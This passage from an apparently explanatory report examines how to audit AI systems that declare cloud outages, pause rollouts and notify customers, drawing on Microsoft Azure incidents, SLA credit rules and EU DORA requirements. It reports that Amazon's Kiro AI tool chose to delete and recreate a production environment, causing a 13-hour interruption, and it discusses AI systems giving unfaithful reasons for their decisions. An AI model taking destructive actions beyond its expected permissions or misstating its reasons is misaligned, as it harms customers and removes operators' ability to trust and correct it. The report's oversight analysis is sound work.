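A record of correct decisions also predicts future performance only while conditions stay similar. Suppose a service had 100 outages last year, 90 of them during rollouts. The system caught 85 of those 90, but only 1 of the 10 at other times. Its overall recall was 86 per cent, and it always gave the error rate as its reason. The provider then suspends rollouts for the holidays. Operators who believe the stated reason will expect the system to work as before, but its recall may now be nearer 10 per cent. If the system had cited the rollout signal,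 they could have arranged extra monitoring before the suspension.

Operators could have found the same weakness by calculating recall separately for periods with and without rollouts. But they could divide the cases in many ways, such as by region, time of day, customer type or software version, and most of the groups will contain too few outages to compare. Operators can use a faithful reason to choose which division to check first.

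Faithful reasons matter most where correctness is hardest to measure. Nobody sees what a paused rollout would have done, so the record of correct pauses is incomplete, and evidence about how the system chooses them matters more. When a pause delays a minor update by five minutes, a provider may decide that preventing an occasional mistake isn't worth the effort of testing the reason. When a pause delays a security fix, an engineer has to decide whether to override the system, and an unfaithful reason could lead the engineer to check the wrong signal.

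## Who should audit, and what outsiders can check

A removal test would help an engineer decide whether to override a pause, but running one requires the decision's saved inputs and a working copy of the system. Most people with access to both work for the provider, and the people who built the system know it best. The customers who depend on its decisions don't have access to either.

### Four possible auditors

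| Check | Team that built the system | Separate internal group | External auditor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | All | All | All, if the contract covers periods without a declaration | Missed and late declarations that affected its own software |
| **Pauses** | All, including random releases | All, including random releases | All except random releases, which need the provider's consent | None |
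| **Notifications** | All | All | All | Notices it received or should have received |
| **Causes** | All, including injected faults | All, including injected faults | All, if the provider injects the faults the auditor chooses | Whether the cause fits its own logs and the provider's later accounts |
| **Reasons** | All, by replay | All, by replay | All, if the auditor can have decisions replayed | Almost none |

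The builders should run every check themselves, because they can usually repair a fault soonest. But neither the system nor their tests will cover a fault they never thought of, and a bad result reflects on their own work.

A separate internal group has nearly the same access as the builders, but it also has much the same incentives if it reports to the executive whose bonus depends on the reliability figures. It should report to someone else, choose its own cases, and have the power to return a decision to human approval.

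An external auditor depends on the provider for fees and access, though not for promotion. The choice of cases is the easiest part of an audit for the provider to influence. If one declaration in ten were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of containing no errors, but a provider that picked the 50 could make sure there were none. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a complete list of declarations.

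Providers may refuse to hand over inputs that contain customers' data. In that case, the auditor can choose the cases and the alterations, then watch the provider's staff run them. The provider can also send the auditor a cryptographic hash of each decision record as soon as the record is created. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Months later, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that a record is unchanged, without having held a copy. The hash can't show that the record was accurate when it was created.

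Customers have the least access. They are independent of the provider, but they also have an interest in the result, because a longer outage can mean a larger refund.

### What a customer can check alone

A customer needs three records of its own: results from probes on at least two outside networks, a log of its failed requests, and a copy of every notice with its arrival time. SBCC IT's *Microsoft Azure (United States West* (2026), a US college's incident log, preserves Microsoft's statement that the July outage began at about 14:44 UTC. At 20:38, the college posted Microsoft's confirmation that the problem was over, 57 minutes after the recovery time given in Microsoft's review. The college's staff may have caused part of that delay, so it is better to have software record when each notice arrives.

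Here is an invented year of such records:

| | Notice received | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer recorded a failure** | 9 | 3 |
| **Customer recorded no failure** | 5 | – |

The customer received notices for 9 of its 12 failures (75 per cent), and 9 of its 14 notices matched a failure (64 per cent). These figures are not the monitoring system's recall and precision, because the three failures without a notice may have started in the customer's own software, and the five unmatched notices may concern resources that were idle at the time. But the customer can now ask the provider what happened at the times of those three failures.

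Several customers can learn much more by sharing their logs. Suppose 40 customers in one region do this, and each has a failure of its own in one of every 1,000 five-minute periods. If those failures are independent, three or more customers will fail in the same period by coincidence about once a year, and four or more about once a century. So if four customers fail at once and no incident is declared, that is good evidence of a missed outage, provided that the customers don't share another supplier, such as an internet provider, that could have failed instead.

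Customers can also compare a provider's statements with one another. flyingpenguin noticed that Microsoft's preliminary review of the July outage called the work device maintenance in its summary and fibre maintenance in one timeline entry. Both phrases could describe the same repair to optical equipment, but a customer could reasonably ask Microsoft which is right.

### What a declaration is worth

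Providers usually promise a level of uptime and credit part of the fee if they miss it. Microsoft tells Azure customers that they don't need a support ticket to receive a credit, and that tickets are for cases where their symptoms don't match the published impact. But the service-level agreement Microsoft published for its online services in 2024 required customers to submit a claim within two months of the end of the billing month, stating when the downtime occurred and how long it lasted. Microsoft then decided in good faith whether it owed a credit. A customer whose outage Brain missed would have no published notice to cite and would have to rely on its own records.

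For a single virtual machine with premium disks, the 2024 agreement offered a credit of 10 per cent of the monthly fee if uptime fell below 99.9 per cent, and 25 per cent if it fell below 99 per cent. In a 31-day month, 99.9 per cent allows 44.6 minutes of downtime. The two tracking sites that copied Microsoft's notice about the July outage recorded durations on either side of that limit:

| Record of the July outage | Duration | Uptime for the month | Credit |
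|---|---|---|---|
| **IsDown** | 44 minutes | 99.901% | None |
| **Pingoru** | 46 minutes | 99.897% | 10% |
| **Microsoft's review** | 297 minutes | 99.335% | 10% |

The table applies to a machine that was unreachable for the whole of each period and had no other downtime that month. A customer who relied on IsDown might not have bothered to claim.

Small differences also matter at the next limit. Microsoft lists the failures of Azure's OpenAI service on 29 May as lasting from 09:39 to 17:05 UTC, or 446 minutes. One per cent of May is 446.4 minutes, so a virtual machine that was down for 446 minutes would have earned a 10 per cent credit, and a start time one minute earlier would have raised it to 25 per cent. The closeness to the limit is a coincidence, and requests to the OpenAI service failed only intermittently.

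Performance targets create a similar incentive. If managers reward teams for having few incidents, a team can meet its target by raising the failure rate at which a problem counts as an incident. Detection will also look faster, because the slow, mild problems that took longest to detect no longer count. An auditor can expose this by applying the old and new definitions to the same telemetry.

An auditor can look for under-reporting by checking whether monthly downtime totals cluster just below the level at which customers are owed credits. Suppose that level is 45 minutes, and 18 services have totals of 40 to 44 minutes while only 6 have totals of 45 to 49. If each service were equally likely to fall in either group, 18 or more of the 24 would fall in the lower group about one time in 90. That result would justify comparing those services' totals with measurements from outside probes, but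 it would not prove that anyone had under-reported an outage.

The public evidence does not show that Microsoft under-reports. In July, its own review reported a much longer outage than either tracker did, and the notice that SBCC IT copied included the early start time. The missed and late notices described earlier are consistent with ordinary mistakes.

### Amazon's dispute over its own AI

In 2026 Amazon publicly disputed whether its AI tools had caused outages. The tools changed software or advised engineers and were not monitoring systems, but the dispute is an example of an operator judging its own AI.

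The first disagreement was about an interruption to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* relied on four people familiar with the matter. Another Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, relied on an internal briefing note and an email about outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon responded to each article with a public statement.

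| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| **AWS, December 2025** | Engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. | An engineer's access was too broad, which could have happened with any tool or a manual change. |
| **Earlier AWS incident** | Employees said another Amazon AI tool was involved. | It was also user error and did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. |
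| **Shopping site, by March 2026** | The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. |
| **Approval** | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. |

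The two accounts of December are compatible if the interruption had more than one cause. It required both the excessive permissions that let Kiro delete the environment and Kiro's choice of deletion as the repair. Amazon is right that people can misuse broad permissions too, but this doesn't show that Kiro's choice played no part.

Amazon says that in the shopping site incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But it calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user error spread too far. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, then the advice was a cause, along with the old wiki page and the missing safeguard. Amazon has good reason to emphasise the safeguard, which would also contain mistakes that don't involve AI. But the incident still belongs in any count of those in which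 AI played a part.

The two sides also seem to be counting different incidents. Amazon's "only one" refers to outages over one week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the document prepared for the meeting linked AI-assisted changes to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon does not say which outage involved the AI tool, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether it was the six-hour failure that drew more than 22,000 user reports (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

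Roytburg adds that the Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says the newspaper had to correct some of its first claims. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing finding. An edit history with the author and reason for each change, together with the AI tools' logs, would help considerably in determining which, but Amazon has published neither.

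The Financial Times reports that an internal Amazon review called the December interruption an "outage", but Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon objected to the term. In its public statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" and says no customers enquired about it. There is no evidence that anyone lost a service credit because of the choice of word.

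### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, which must report major technology incidents to their regulators. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025):

- The first notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it.
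- An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the first notification.
- The final report, which must include the root causes, is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

A firm that classifies an incident as major only after the 24 hours have passed has four hours from that point. Suppose a bank becomes aware of an outage at 09:30 on Monday:

| Bank classifies the incident as major | First notification due |
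|---|---|
| **Monday, 12:00** | Monday, 16:00 |
| **Tuesday, 08:30** | Tuesday, 09:30 |
| **Tuesday, 10:00** | Tuesday, 14:00 |

In the last two rows, classifying the incident 90 minutes later moves the deadline by four and a half hours. If a bank lets an AI system classify its incidents, an auditor should check those times as well as the classifications.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) requires every report to be "complete and accurate", although firms may use estimates in the first two stages and must update earlier information where necessary. It makes no exception for text that software wrote. Firms must measure downtime from when the service became fully or partly unavailable to users, not from when anyone declared an outage. A bank that copied the 16:00 start time from Microsoft's notices in October 2025 would have needed to check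 it against its own records. The form also has a field for how the firm discovered the incident, but one of the options, "monitoring systems", doesn't distinguish a fixed alarm from an AI system.

A bank may pay another company to file its reports but remains fully responsible for them, according to the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It must also tell clients without undue delay about major incidents that affect their financial interests.

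Under DORA, contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions must give the financial firm, a third party it appoints, and the regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" over the supplier (reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*). Firms can pool their audits where appropriate, according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. Pooling makes sense for a system like Brain, since hundreds of banks would otherwise ask for the same tests. EU overseers can also inspect the premises of suppliers they have designated as critical (Springlex, *Article 39 Inspections*, 2022).

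These rules leave large gaps. A hospital or shop that uses the same cloud gets no audit rights from DORA. The accuracy rule covers a financial firm's report to its regulator, but not the supplier's notices to customers. The provisions require root causes but do not mention the reason an automated system gave for its decision, and they set no minimum precision or recall. They also don't specifically require a supplier to save the inputs to each decision, so a bank with unrestricted access could still find that nobody had kept the inputs needed to replay one.

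### A workable audit cycle

The provider's own staff can do most of the routine work, as long as someone else repeats part of it.

| When | What to check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| **Every incident** | Save the decision record and every notice. Record when impact, declaration and notification occurred. Confirm that any pause stopped the right rollout. Grade the stated cause once the final review appears. | The builders, with the internal group grading causes |
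| **Every month** | Review random samples of declarations, pauses and notices, and a stratified sample of hours without a declaration. Run removal tests on about 30 decisions. | Internal group |
| **After each change to the model, prompt or thresholds** | Replay saved cases, inject new faults, and repeat the cue and calibration tests before the new version acts on anything. | Internal group |
| **Every year** | Draw new samples, repeat the monthly checks, and examine every change to the definition of an outage. | External auditor |

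DORA is a precedent for combining internal and external auditors. It requires some financial firms to test their systems with simulated attacks. Firms that use their own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders.

Reviewers can compare a new version with the old one by judging only the cases where their answers differ. Suppose the two versions give the same answer in 470 of 500 saved cases, and reviewers find the old version right in 18 of the other 30 and the new one right in 12. The new version's accuracy is 1.2 percentage points lower, but if the versions were equally accurate, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. The provider should test more cases before concluding that the update made things worse. Reviewers also need to sample the 470 cases to look for errors that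 both versions share.

### When a person should approve

Microsoft's main argument for full automation in Brain is speed, and the July outage supports it. By flyingpenguin's count, engineers needed three hours to begin reversing the repair, the reversal took 41 minutes, and full recovery took another 75. If software had linked the outage to the repair and started reversing it at 14:50, and the later steps had taken just as long, services would have recovered at 16:46 instead of 19:41. This estimate may be too optimistic, because Microsoft's automated recovery system could not reach the failed devices.

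The case for requiring approval is strongest when an action is hard to undo. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer's permissions were broader than Amazon expected, and nobody required a second person's approval. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Preventing software from deleting something customers are using is worth a few minutes' delay.

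Pausing a rollout is easier to undo. Suppose a system proposes 100 pauses, of which 80 would stop a harmful rollout and 20 are mistakes. An engineer reviews each pause before it takes effect, which takes six minutes, and prevents 15 of the mistakes. The harmful rollouts then run for an extra 480 minutes in total (80 × 6), so requiring approval is worthwhile only if a mistaken pause does more harm than 32 minutes of a harmful rollout (480 / 15). For most updates it probably doesn't, so the system can pause immediately and an engineer can review the pauses afterwards, starting with those that affect security fixes.

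By the same reasoning, the system can probably send the first customer notice automatically if it covers only symptoms, services and regions. A person should approve any statement that a cause is confirmed, since customers act on such statements and corrections may not reach them. A person should also approve resuming a paused rollout if only the error rate has changed.

Audit results can then move a decision in either direction:

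| Result | What returns to human approval |
|---|---|
| **Precision is clearly below the agreed minimum, or appears to be for two months running** | That type of action |
| **Customers received a wrong cause described as confirmed** | All statements about causes, until engineers find out why |
| **Stated reasons fail more removal tests than the provider agreed to accept** | Decisions in which engineers rely on the reason, such as whether to resume a rollout |
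| **Decision records are missing or don't match their hashes** | Every action by that part of the system |
| **Much less telemetry than usual is arriving from a region** | Actions there that are hard to undo, until the data returns |
| **A new version has not passed its tests** | Every action by the new version |

"Clearly below" needs a definition. If the minimum precision for pauses is 90 per cent and reviewers find that 33 of 40 pauses were right, the observed precision is 83 per cent, but the Wilson interval runs from 68 to 91 per cent, which includes the minimum. One such month is a warning, and a second should end automatic pausing. Automation should start or resume only when the whole interval is above 90 per cent, which requires at least 35 reviewed cases even if the system made no mistakes.

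Approval needs testing, because an engineer who sees a hundred correct proposals in a row may stop reading them. The internal group can occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be wrong, disconnected so that approving it has no effect, and count how many of these the engineers reject. If they approve nine out of ten, the approval step is delaying the system's decisions while preventing very few of its mistakes.
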